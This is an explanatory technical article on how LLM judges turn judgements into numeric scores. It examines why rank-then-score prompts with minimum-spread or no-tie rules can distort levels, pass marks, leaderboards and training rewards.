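# Forced score spreads in LLM-as-judge prompts: how ranking before scoring can distort numeric judgements

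## How does a language model turn a judgement into a number?

A large language model (LLM) can grade text as well as write it. Someone gives the model a question, one or more responses and some criteria, and the model returns a score, a choice between two responses, or a yes or no. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, and a model used this way is a judge. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain its appeal largely by cost. Expert graders are thorough but slow and expensive, while older automatic measures mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. Judges now help to compare models, select training data and supply the rewards that developers use to train new models.

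Language models used as judges often give numeric scores, and those scores depend on the prompt. Besides a scale and a list of criteria, some prompts require the judge to rank several responses before scoring any of them, and to keep the scores a set distance apart. The effect of these requirements is easier to understand by first looking at a simpler prompt, with one response and one scale.

### From prompt to score

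Here is an invented example of a short judge prompt:

> Rate the response below from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Reply with the number only.
>
> Question: Why does ice float?
>
> Response: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it.

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or numerals. At every step, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After the prompt above, nearly all the probability should be on the numerals from 1 to 10. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 40% and 8 a probability of 60%. Software can turn this distribution into a score in several ways.

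Usually the software takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the score is 8. It can also draw a token at random in line with the probabilities. The score is then 8 in about six runs out of ten and 7 in the other four, for the very same response. Or it can use the whole distribution and report the mean:

0.40 × 7 + 0.60 × 8 = 7.6

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) gives the general rule for the mean score as s = Σ p(y) · y, where y runs over the score tokens and p(y) is the probability of each. The choice between the mean and the most likely score matters most for close responses. If a second response gets 10% on 7 and 90% on 8, greedy decoding gives both responses an 8, but the first has a mean of 7.6 and the second 7.9. Wang, Zhang and Choi (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025) and Liu, James and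 colleagues (*JudgeMoE*, 2026) found that using the distribution usually works better than taking the single most likely token.

Averaging can give the wrong score, because a two-digit score may take up more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored from 0 to 100 but almost always produced a single digit as its first token. Averaging over that token would have turned an 85 into an 8. Reading the score from ordinary text output can also fail, because a program has to find the number in the text. When Wang and colleagues' program found no valid score, it recorded a 1, the lowest on the scale.

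The text before the numeral also affects it. If the judge writes an explanation first, the model computes its score probabilities with that explanation as part of the input, and the distribution narrows. Wang and colleagues measured this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on single responses from the benchmark RewardBench. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distribution's standard deviation averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

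Language models also favour some numbers over others. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, but gave the numbers next to them an average of only 0.002 each. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. No judge used more than 37 of the 101 possible values, and the scores were only as varied as if each judge had used roughly 7 to 12 values equally often.

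Even the choice of scale can change the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge the same responses against the same criteria on thirteen scales, then converted every score to a 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Across six benchmarks and the twelve other scales, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than ten points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale and the prompt that produced it.

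### One response, two, or several

The ice prompt uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one response and gives it a score. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and says which is better. The prompt writer must then decide how to handle ties, meaning a verdict that neither response is better or, where there are scores, two equal numbers. Gu and colleagues list three arrangements: two options with no tie, three options including a tie, and four options with separate ties for "both good" and "both bad". The prompt in *CARE* (2026) allows no ties. Its seven-step scale omits the middle step, and the judge must call one response slightly better even when the two are very close.

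In joint scoring the judge sees several responses in one prompt and scores each of them. Wang and colleagues, who call the two-response version pairwise scoring, point out that the two scores are not independent. The judge writes the first score and conditions on it when writing the second. In symbols,

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁)

where the last term is the probability of the second score given the first. A 9 for response A is thus part of the input when the judge comes to response B. Pointwise scores from separate runs have no such link. A judge can also order a list without scoring it: one prompt that Wang and colleagues tested calls for a ranking of seven responses and leaves ties to chance.

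Any of these forms can include a rubric, a written guide to what earns which score. Some rubrics divide the marks among criteria. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge awards up to 20 of 100 points for a correct result and up to 2 for formal matters such as citation. Other rubrics describe each band of the scale. The clarity rubric in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), for example, has ten bands, from incomprehensible to very clear. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a list of score options makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question.

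### Level, order and gap

If a judge gives responses A, B and C scores of 9, 8 and 4, the level is how good each response is, with A and B strong and C weak. The order is how they rank, with A first, B second and C third. The gap is how much better one response is than another, with A slightly better than B and both much better than C. Scores of 6, 5 and 1 would keep the order and the gaps but lower the level. Scores of 9, 5 and 4 would keep the order and leave A and C unchanged, but move B from just below A to just above C.

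Choosing the best response requires only the order of the scores, and A comes first in all three sets. Developers do this in best-of-N selection, where a model generates N responses and they keep the one with the highest score. The method is weak when responses tie for the top score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) breaks such ties in favour of the response generated first. Gondara and colleagues broke them at random, and with simple accept-or-reject verdicts the top score was tied for 77–78% of the questions, so most of those selections were made by chance.

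Whether an item reaches a pass mark depends on the absolute value of its score, not only on its rank. With a pass mark of 6, scores of 9, 8 and 4 for A, B and C let A and B through, while scores of 6, 5 and 1 let only A through, although the order is the same. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) makes the same distinction for human raters. Raters need to agree only on the order to pick out the highest-rated faces, but they must agree on the absolute values to pick every face above a fixed score. In work on LLM judges, calibration is how closely a judge's scores match a reference, such as human scores, in absolute value as well as order. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) names reward modelling, grading by rubric and feedback to students as uses that require calibration.

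When developers use scores as rewards, the gaps between the scores may matter as well as their order. In one common form of reinforcement learning, developers score a group of responses to the same question, then train the model towards the responses above the group's average and away from those below it. If responses A, B and C score 9, 8 and 4, the average is 7, so training encourages B. If B scores 5 instead, the average is 6 and training discourages B, even though the ranking is the same.

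### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose people score five responses 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge scores the same five 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The judge has the order exactly right and is two points too high every time. The usual measures of agreement give very different pictures of this judge:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | Order only | 1.00 |
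| Mean absolute error | Average distance in points | 2.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass mark 6 | Pass or fail, beyond chance agreement | 0.29 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Scores, with large misses weighing more | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Scores, apart from a constant offset | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Scores, including any offset | 0.71 |

Rank correlation runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that both raters order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order oppositely, and divides by a total. The choice of total matters when there are ties. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the true order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Tau-a gives 0.67 and tau-b gives 0.82, because tau-b divides by a smaller total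 when the judge ties a pair. But since the judge ties a and b, someone using its verdicts to choose the best response would pick a only half the time.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, ignoring direction. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it together with signed bias, which is the average difference with the plus or minus sign kept. Here the bias is +2, so the judge is lenient. A judge that scored half the responses two points too high and the rest two points too low would have the same mean absolute error but no bias.

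Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Its formula, as in *AdversaBench* (2026), is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and Pₑ the share to expect if each rated independently at their usual rates. With a pass mark of 6, the people in the example pass two responses and the judge passes four. They agree on three of the five, so Pₒ is 0.60. Chance alone would give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which leaves a kappa of 0.16 / 0.56, or 0.29. Raw agreement can flatter a judge a good deal: in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The correction can also mislead in the other direction. When one label dominates, chance agreement is already high, and kappa can come out low for raters who agree on nearly everything.

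Quadratic-weighted kappa suits scores better than pass-or-fail verdicts because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) report it alongside Spearman's correlation in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, because Spearman's correlation does not change when a marker is uniformly harsh or lenient.

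Intraclass correlation is based on a model of scores, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* writes as the sum of an overall mean, a contribution from the item, a contribution from the rater, and noise. The coefficient is the share of the total variation that comes from the items. The absolute-agreement version includes variation from the raters in that total, while the consistency version leaves it out. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value as a sign of systematic bias. The example shows this pattern, with a consistency value of 1.00 and an absolute-agreement value of 0.71.

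Scores can also look right as a set even when individual scores are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives them the same marks in reverse order. The average and spread are exactly right, but the rank correlation is −1.

Some measures of agreement don't detect stretched gaps between scores. If people give three responses 6, 7 and 8 and a judge gives them 4, 7 and 10, the rank correlation is 1 and the signed bias is zero. Pearson correlation is also 1, because it stays the same when every gap grows by the same factor. Mean absolute error does reflect the difference, at 1.33 points. Pearson correlation is undefined when a judge gives every response the same score, as the judge in *BenGER* did for all 15 model-written solutions on part of the rubric.

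### A rank-then-score prompt with a minimum-spread rule

Pointwise scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found, and some prompts contain instructions against it. The prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* demands the full range from 0 to 10 and scores that differentiate between responses. The one in *CARE* rules out ties. The prompt below is an illustration and comes from no published system. It combines demands of this kind with a ranking step and a fixed distance:

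> You will read one question and four responses, A to D.
>
> Step 1. Rank the four responses from best to worst.
>
> Step 2. Give each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The scores must follow your ranking. No two responses may have the same score. The best response must score at least 4 points more than the worst.
>
> Write your answer in this form:
>
> Ranking: [best], [second], [third], [worst]
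>
> Scores: A = [score], B = [score], C = [score], D = [score]
>
> Question: [text]
>
> Response A: [text]
>
> Response B: [text]
>
> Response C: [text]
>
> Response D: [text]

Step 1 makes this a rank-then-score prompt, a joint-scoring prompt in which the judge ranks the responses before writing any scores. When the judge writes the first score, the ranking is already part of its input. The 4-point requirement is a minimum-spread rule. Such a rule can also apply to neighbours in the ranking, for example by requiring at least two points between each response and the next.

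This prompt differs from the ice prompt in three ways. The judge receives all four responses together, must rank them before scoring them, and is not allowed to give close scores. If response B gets an 8 from a pointwise prompt and a 5 from this one, any of the three differences could be the reason.

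## Why do prompts ask judges to spread their scores?

Prompt writers add rules like the four-point minimum because judges often give nearly every response the same score, usually a high one. This bunching in a narrow part of the scale, called score compression, makes the scores less useful in several ways.

One reason, described earlier, is that when several responses tie for the top score in best-of-N selection, the scores don't show which one to keep.

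Ties also weaken training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common version of the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, give its formula as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the score of response i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and Aᵢ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that response or away from it. If all four responses in a group score 9, each one sits exactly at the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The division by σ does mean that stretching every gap by the same factor has no effect: scores of 7, 8 and 9 and scores of 4, 7 and 10 both give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Under this method, spreading the scores matters only if it splits ties or makes some gaps grow more than others.

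Noise is more likely to reverse a comparison when the scores are close together. If a judge's scores move by a point from one run to the next, a 9 will still rank above a 4, but an 8 and a 9 may swap places.

The best argument for a spreading instruction is that it could make the judge read more thoroughly. A judge that sees only one response may miss that it leaves out an important exception. The omission is much easier to spot beside a response that includes the exception. If an instruction to separate the two leads the judge to look for such differences, the new scores will contain information that the pointwise scores lacked.

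### How much do scores bunch?

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured compression in 12 judges, three of them trained specifically for judging. The judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts from a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. They scored each response on its own, ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the ten-point scale, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and rejected ones only slightly lower. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Scores for the same response also varied across repeats. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of scores matched the response's most common score, compared with only 40–50% for the least consistent.

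The study reports how often each judge scored the preferred response higher than the rejected one, and how often it scored it at least as high. The difference between these two figures is the share of ties, and whatever remains is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Three of the judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
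| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The "right" order here is the one GPT-4 preferred, so the figures do not measure agreement with people. Moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point one reduced ties but increased wrong orders for all 12 judges. Llama 3's right orders rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong orders by 4.3. InternLM2.5's rose by 17.4 and 17.8, so splitting its ties was about as good as chance. The ten-point prompt in the paper's appendix has a rubric with ten levels, but one line still limits the score to an integer between 1 and 5. If the judges received that version, the contradiction may explain some of the extra errors.

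Compression also depends heavily on the judge, as *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found with research-level mathematics. Each of the paper's original problems came with one solution by an expert and nine by language models, four correct and five wrong. Four judges scored the solutions one at a time under the same rubric, which reserves a 10 for a rigorous and completely correct solution. The two GPT-OSS judges, open models from OpenAI, used much of the scale from 1 to 10. The two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, gave mostly scores near 10. Uniformly good work cannot explain these high scores, because half of the solutions were wrong.

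The judges with the wider spread were not clearly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Son and colleagues report AUC, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong solution in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counting half. The larger Qwen judge reached 69.5% and the smaller GPT-OSS judge 69.0%. The GPT-OSS judges were better at picking a single solution. Their top-scoring solution was correct 67% and 72% of the time, compared with 61% and 63% for the Qwen judges. Each judge scored every solution 64 times, which probably makes the Qwen judges look better than they would in a single run, because averaging can separate solutions that would otherwise tie.

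Rewording the prompt hardly changed the order of the solutions. Son and colleagues had the GPT-OSS judges repeat the scoring with two other prompts, one for 0–7 proof grading and one for a correct-or-incorrect verdict. Rank correlations between the three prompts ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. They did not try this with the Qwen judges, which had more room to improve.

### Possible causes

Sometimes the responses are about equally good. Current models write competent answers to most ordinary requests, so a judge that gives five of them an 8 may be right. The preference data above do not rule this out, because one response could deserve 8.4 and another 8.1, and both would round to 8. Human raters are not especially severe either. Their scores on one benchmark in the same study averaged 3.81 out of 5.

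A rubric's wording can also push scores up. In the ten-point rubric from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a response that follows the instruction well and is fairly helpful earns a 6, and a strong response with minor issues earns a 7. By that standard, an average between 7 and 8 could be fair for competent responses that lost to better ones.

The researchers themselves put the generous scores down to the lack of anything to compare with, since most responses look strong in isolation. They also blame the scoring format, because a whole-number score can hide a difference that is present in the model's probabilities. To recover such differences, they built three "latent judges", which take the score from signals inside the model:

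- The first is the mean of the score probabilities, as in the ice example.
- The second comes from a yes-or-no question about whether the response is good, and the score is the probability of "yes".
- The third is a probe, a small classifier that the researchers train on the model's internal activations at the point where it is about to give a rating.

None of these methods requires an instruction to spread the scores. To test them, the researchers collected responses from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared each method's order with a ranking by GPT-5-mini. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.30 for ordinary ten-point scores and 0.45 for the mean of the probabilities. With Selene-1, it rose from 0.40 to 0.48. This suggests that the models had detected differences that their written scores did not show. However, the judging prompts also differed, since only the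 ordinary one had the judge write feedback before the score, so the new readout may not explain the whole improvement.

The method also fails badly with some models. Using the mean of the probabilities lowered Qwen3 14B's correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, while a probe on the same model reached 0.46. A better order also did not bring better scores for individual responses. On benchmarks with ratings from people or GPT-4, Llama's ordinary scores had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the mean of the probabilities. According to the paper, latent scores can be stretched or shifted freely without changing their order. Stretching them would fill the scale, but someone would still have to check the stretched scores against a reference.

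A judge may also bunch its scores because it misses errors. Son and colleagues found that the gap between a judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply on problems the judge could not solve itself. They then examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem but that a different evaluation method had marked down. Of these, 71% skipped steps a reader would need to check the solution, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning.

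The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Joint scoring could help if the judge has nothing to compare a response with, and a finer readout could help if whole numbers are too coarse. But if the responses are equally good, or if the judge cannot detect their flaws, telling it to spread its scores will only produce gaps that have no basis.

### The three rounds of scoring in *You're Hired*

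Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *You're Hired* how they dealt with an extreme case of compression. They wanted to pick a team of four language models from a pool. In one of their methods, an interviewer model questions and scores each candidate, and the four highest scorers form the team. The ten candidates in the first pool were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different additional training, and so was the interviewer.

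1. **Separate scores.** The interviewer put four questions to each candidate, on skills such as reasoning and programming, with instructions to include traps such as a false premise. It then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The rubric was strict: it reserved 9 and 10 for flawless answers that catch subtleties, set 7 to 8 for correct answers at textbook level, and ruled out rewarding fluency or length. All ten candidates still received 9 or 9.5, although Cao and colleagues saw clear differences in the quality of their answers.

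2. **Joint scores.** The interviewer next received up to ten anonymous transcripts in one prompt and scored them again. The prompt stated that it "MUST differentiate" between candidates whose answers differed in correctness, depth or honesty about uncertainty. Equal scores were still acceptable for candidates of indistinguishable quality, but only after a second look for a concrete difference. These scores replaced the earlier ones. For a second pool of 32 candidates, which was too large for one prompt, the researchers averaged three rounds with different groupings.

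3. **Tie-breaking.** Where candidates still had equal scores, the interviewer had to rank them with no ties. The procedure then spread their scores upwards in line with the ranking, but kept them below the next score in the pool and below 10. If B, C and D tied at 8 and A had a 9, for example, they might end up with 8.6, 8.3 and 8.0.

The joint round let the interviewer compare the transcripts for the first time, so it may have found real differences. The tie-breaking round is harder to defend as measurement. In the example, B ranked ahead of C, but a formula set the gap of 0.3, which would be the same whether B were barely better or far better. This does no harm if the scores are used only to choose the top four. The new scores always stay below the next higher score, so they cannot overturn an order from the joint round. However, they would be misleading as ratings of how good each candidate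 is.

Cao and colleagues tested how well the chosen teams performed, but not whether the scores were accurate. They tried each selection method on three tasks with four ways of combining the models, making twelve settings. In the first pool, the interview method beat the average of randomly chosen teams in nine settings, losing three of the four programming comparisons. In the second pool, it won six. The paper reports no human ratings of the interviews and no results for teams chosen by the first-round scores, so the effect of the re-scoring is unknown. Even perfect scores might not have produced the best teams, because models that do well alone do not always work well together.

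### Spreading instructions, from mild to strict

The mildest instructions only tell the judge to be strict. In the University of Idaho blog post *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton tested this on a sample of 400 items, using explanations by four models. GPT-OSS 120B scored the explanations on nine criteria with five levels each. The original prompt already called for very critical evaluations, and the new version added three lines telling the judge to be harsh, two of which also told it to be fair. Average scores fell for all four models on eight of the nine criteria, and the scores spread more widely. On the ninth, relevance, almost every explanation still received a 5.

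For coherence, the four models' averages ranged from 4.84 to 4.89 under the original prompt and from 3.63 to 4.50 under the harsh one. Most of the added range came from GPT-OSS, which was judging its own explanations. Its average dropped by 1.23 points, while the other three dropped by 0.39 to 0.53. Overton thought the judge might be overreacting. He had no human scores for comparison, so the extra spread could reflect real flaws or just a harsher tone.

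A stronger instruction is to use the whole scale. For example, the prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* requires the full range from 0 to 10. This rule still allows ties, but taken literally, it requires some low scores even if every response is good.

A prompt can also restrict which numbers the judge may use. One prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), Kim and colleagues' comparison of thirteen scales, has the judge choose from a list of permitted values. If the list were 1, 4, 7 and 10, any two different scores would be at least three points apart, but the judge could still give ties.

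Other prompts discourage ties directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a pairwise prompt whose answer format included a tie option, but only for responses that were "truly indistinguishable". The joint round in *You're Hired* similarly left room for equal scores. The pairwise scale in *CARE* has no middle step, so the judge cannot record a tie.

Park and colleagues extended the ban to joint scoring. Their judges evaluate answers to questions about images, and the prompt for ranking a batch of answers begins "DO NOT assign the same score to multiple assistants". The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, but a program keeps only the order and compares it with a human ranking. Exaggerated gaps don't affect the result, but an arbitrary choice between two equal answers does. The prompts for single answers and for pairs contain no such ban, and for pairs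 the program can record a tie when the two scores fall in the same range.

Requiring a fixed minimum gap between scores is stricter still. None of the published prompts above sets one in points, but a ban on equal scores has a similar effect when scores are whole numbers. Responses ranked next to each other must then differ by at least one point, so the scores of five responses must span at least four points, however similar the responses are.

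## What does a minimum-spread rule do to the scores?

A minimum-spread rule matters only when the judge's scores would otherwise be closer together than the rule allows. If the scores without the rule are correct, the smallest change that puts the best and worst responses at least four points apart on a scale from 1 to 10 is a lower limit on the distortion. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates such a rule, so we don't know how far real judges exceed that limit.

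### The smallest change that satisfies the rule

Call the highest score b and the lowest w. If they are already four points apart, nothing has to change. Otherwise there is a shortfall:

d = 4 − (b − w)

The judge can close the gap d by raising the best response's score by u and lowering the worst's by v, where u + v = d. The total squared change, u² + v², is smallest when u and v both equal d/2. The scores in between don't change, because moving them would add to the total without widening the range.

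For four responses worth 8, the shortfall is 4. One of them rises to 10, another falls to 6, and the total squared change is 4 + 4 = 8. The judge could also leave three responses at 8 and drop the fourth to 4, but the squared change would then be 16. Here are five sets:

| Scores without the rule | Nearest scores that satisfy it | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10, 8, 8, 6 | 8 | 8 |
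| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, 7, 7, 6 | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 9.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 10, 9.5, 9.5, 6 | 9.5 | 8.75 |

In the last row, the best response can rise by only half a point before it reaches 10, the top of the scale, so the worst has to fall by three and a half. The mean drops by 0.75 even though the judge's opinion of the responses has not changed.

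Other versions of the rule change the scores more. The example prompt at the start also bans ties and fractions, so four 8s become 10, 9, 8 and 6, or 10, 8, 7 and 6, with a squared change of 9. A rule that puts two points between each response and the next turns four 8s into 10, 8, 6 and 4, with a squared change of 24 and a mean of 7. That rule is impossible to follow with six responses, because five gaps of two points add up to ten points and the scale spans only nine.

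A real judge need not make the smallest change. It could score four responses that each deserve an 8 as 9, 7, 5 and 3, which also satisfies the four-point rule. The total squared change would be 36 instead of 8, and the mean would fall from 8 to 6. A reader could not tell these scores from those in the fourth row of the table, where the same numbers are accurate.

The rule would probably change scores often. The preferred and rejected responses in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had such similar average scores that many pairs would need a large adjustment to be four points apart.

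### Scores from different sets stop being comparable

In the table, one response worth 5 ends up with a 7, and one worth 8 ends up with a 6. Anyone who compares the two scores will conclude that the mediocre response is better. With a pass mark of 7, the good response fails and the mediocre one passes.

The reversal can be even larger near the top of the scale. Four perfect responses become 10, 10, 10 and 6, so a response that deserves full marks can score lower than one from another set that deserves a 5.

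The same response can also get very different scores depending on which other responses are in the group. If a response worth 8 is grouped with three worth 9, the nearest permitted scores are 6 for that response and 10, 9 and 9 for the others. If it is grouped with three worth 7, the nearest permitted scores are 9.5 for that response and 7, 7 and 5.5 for the others, so it scores three and a half points higher only because the other responses are worse.

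Comparative scores have a problem of this kind even without a spread rule. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a judge score documents for search queries, ten documents at a time, and converted the scores into preferences between documents. Preferences within one query determine the order of the documents and the relative gaps between them, but not the overall level of the scores, because adding a point to every document leaves the preferences unchanged. The gaps also aren't comparable across queries. The estimated relevance per unit of gap ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries, about a threefold difference.

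They then used yes-or-no questions about each document to put all the queries on one scale. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within each query stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from correcting the level of the scores and the gaps between them, which a minimum-spread rule disturbs.

The scoring prompt that Schmidt and colleagues print bans equal scores but tells the judge to keep nearly indistinguishable documents only 0.1 to 0.2 apart on a scale from −5 to +5. That is 1–2% of the scale, compared with 44% for a four-point gap on a scale from 1 to 10. A ban on ties therefore distorts the scores very little if the judge may use small fractions.

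### The rule also stretches noise

Judges' scores vary from run to run. Suppose four responses are equally good and each score varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores will differ by chance by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 1.03 points. A required spread of 4 points is almost four times as large.

Without the rule, noise of this size would almost never produce a four-point gap, so a reader who sees a 10 and a 6 will take the difference to be real. Stretching the scores also doesn't help separate real differences from noise, because it enlarges both. A real half-point difference that is hard to see through half a point of noise is just as hard to see when both are four times as large.

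The rule could still improve the scores if the judge tied two responses that are far apart in quality. Suppose the judge gives both an 8, but one deserves 8 + g/2 and the other 8 − g/2, so the true gap is g. Each score is then off by g/2. If the rule changes the scores to 10 and 6, in the right order, each is off by |2 − g/2|, which is less than g/2 only if g is greater than 2. If the judge sometimes gets the order wrong, g must be even larger for the rule to help on average.

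When two responses tie because their scores were rounded to whole numbers, the real gap between them is at most one point. If they deserve 8.4 and 8.1, scoring both 8 gives errors of 0.4 and 0.1, while scoring them 10 and 6 to satisfy the rule gives errors of 1.6 and 2.1. The case for the rule therefore depends on judges overlooking large differences until the prompt makes them look, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether they do.

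### Ten responses and ten possible scores

A ban on ties removes information about the level as the set grows. Suppose that the judge must use whole numbers from 1 to 10 and no two responses may have the same score. The average score for the set can then fall only within these limits:

| Responses in the set | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
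| 6 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With ten responses, the judge has to use every score from 1 to 10 exactly once. The mean is therefore 5.5 whether the responses are all brilliant or all terrible. Each score equals 11 minus the response's rank, so neighbouring responses are always one point apart, even if they are almost identical or very different.

Psychologists call scores like these ipsative, meaning that they measure how an item compares with others in its own set but not with items elsewhere. One response can gain a point only if other responses lose a total of one point. If a developer improves all ten responses equally, no score changes.

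Smaller sets are only partly ipsative. The mean of four distinct whole-number scores can still range from 2.5 to 8.5, so it carries some information about quality. A rule that requires a spread of at least four points but allows ties is less restrictive, and the mean of four scores can then range from 2 to 9.

### What this means for each use

Picking the best response requires only the order, so the rule does no harm as long as the judge ranks the responses correctly. It may even help by making the judge break a tie. The rule causes problems if someone also uses the winning score to decide whether the response is good enough to send, because the best of four mediocre responses gets a 7, which looks acceptable.

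The rule does much more harm to pass marks. Under a four-point rule, the lowest score in a set cannot be above 6 and the highest cannot be below 5. Regardless of quality, a pass mark of 7 therefore fails at least one response in every set, and a pass mark of 5 lets at least one through. The number of failures also depends on the size of the sets. With a pass mark of 7, at least 50 out of 100 excellent responses will fail if the judge scores them in pairs, at least 25 if it scores them in fours and at least 10 if it scores them in tens.

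Averages over time lose part of any improvement near the top of the scale. If four responses are all worth s, and s lies between 8 and 10, the nearest permitted scores are 10, s, s and 6. Their mean is

(10 + s + s + 6) / 4 = 4 + s/2

so an improvement from 8 to 10 shows up as a rise from 8 to 9. With pairs it disappears completely, since two equal responses in this range always get a 10 and a 6. The Qwen judges in the mathematics study by Son and colleagues, whose scores piled up near 10, are the kind of judge for which this loss would be greatest.

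When leaderboards average scores over many questions, the rule can make a small, consistent advantage look large. Suppose system A deserves 8.1 on every question and three rivals deserve 8. Under the rule, A gets a 10 every time, while the rivals get two 8s and a 6. If each rival gets the 6 equally often, each averages 7.33, and A's lead grows from 0.1 to 2.67. The pairwise scale in *CARE* can have a similar effect because it omits the middle score, 3. A judge that always leans very slightly towards response A must give a 2 every time, so averaging over more questions doesn't move the result closer to 3.

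If the systems are equally good, their averages will eventually converge, but slowly. Suppose each system's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 from question to question without the rule. Under the rule, a system gets a 10, an 8 or a 6 mostly by luck, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.4. The leaderboard then needs about eight times as many questions for an equally precise average. If systems face different rivals, those compared with strong rivals will also score lower than equally good systems compared with weak ones.

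Gaps also matter when developers train models on preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse response, because some developers discard pairs where the difference is small. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, did this using human ratings of how strongly one response beat the other. They dropped weak preferences and very long inputs, which left about 21,000 of more than 40,000 samples. A filter like this would not work with forced scores, because every set contains at least one pair with a four-point gap. Two equally good responses scored 10 and 6 would enter the training data as a clear preference.

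### Rewards that depend on the group

Reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because GRPO, the method described earlier, already rescales (normalises) the scores within each group. It gives these rewards for five sets of scores:

| Scores | Rewards after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 8, 8, 6 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 8.1, 8, 8, 7.9 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 8, 8, 8, 7 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
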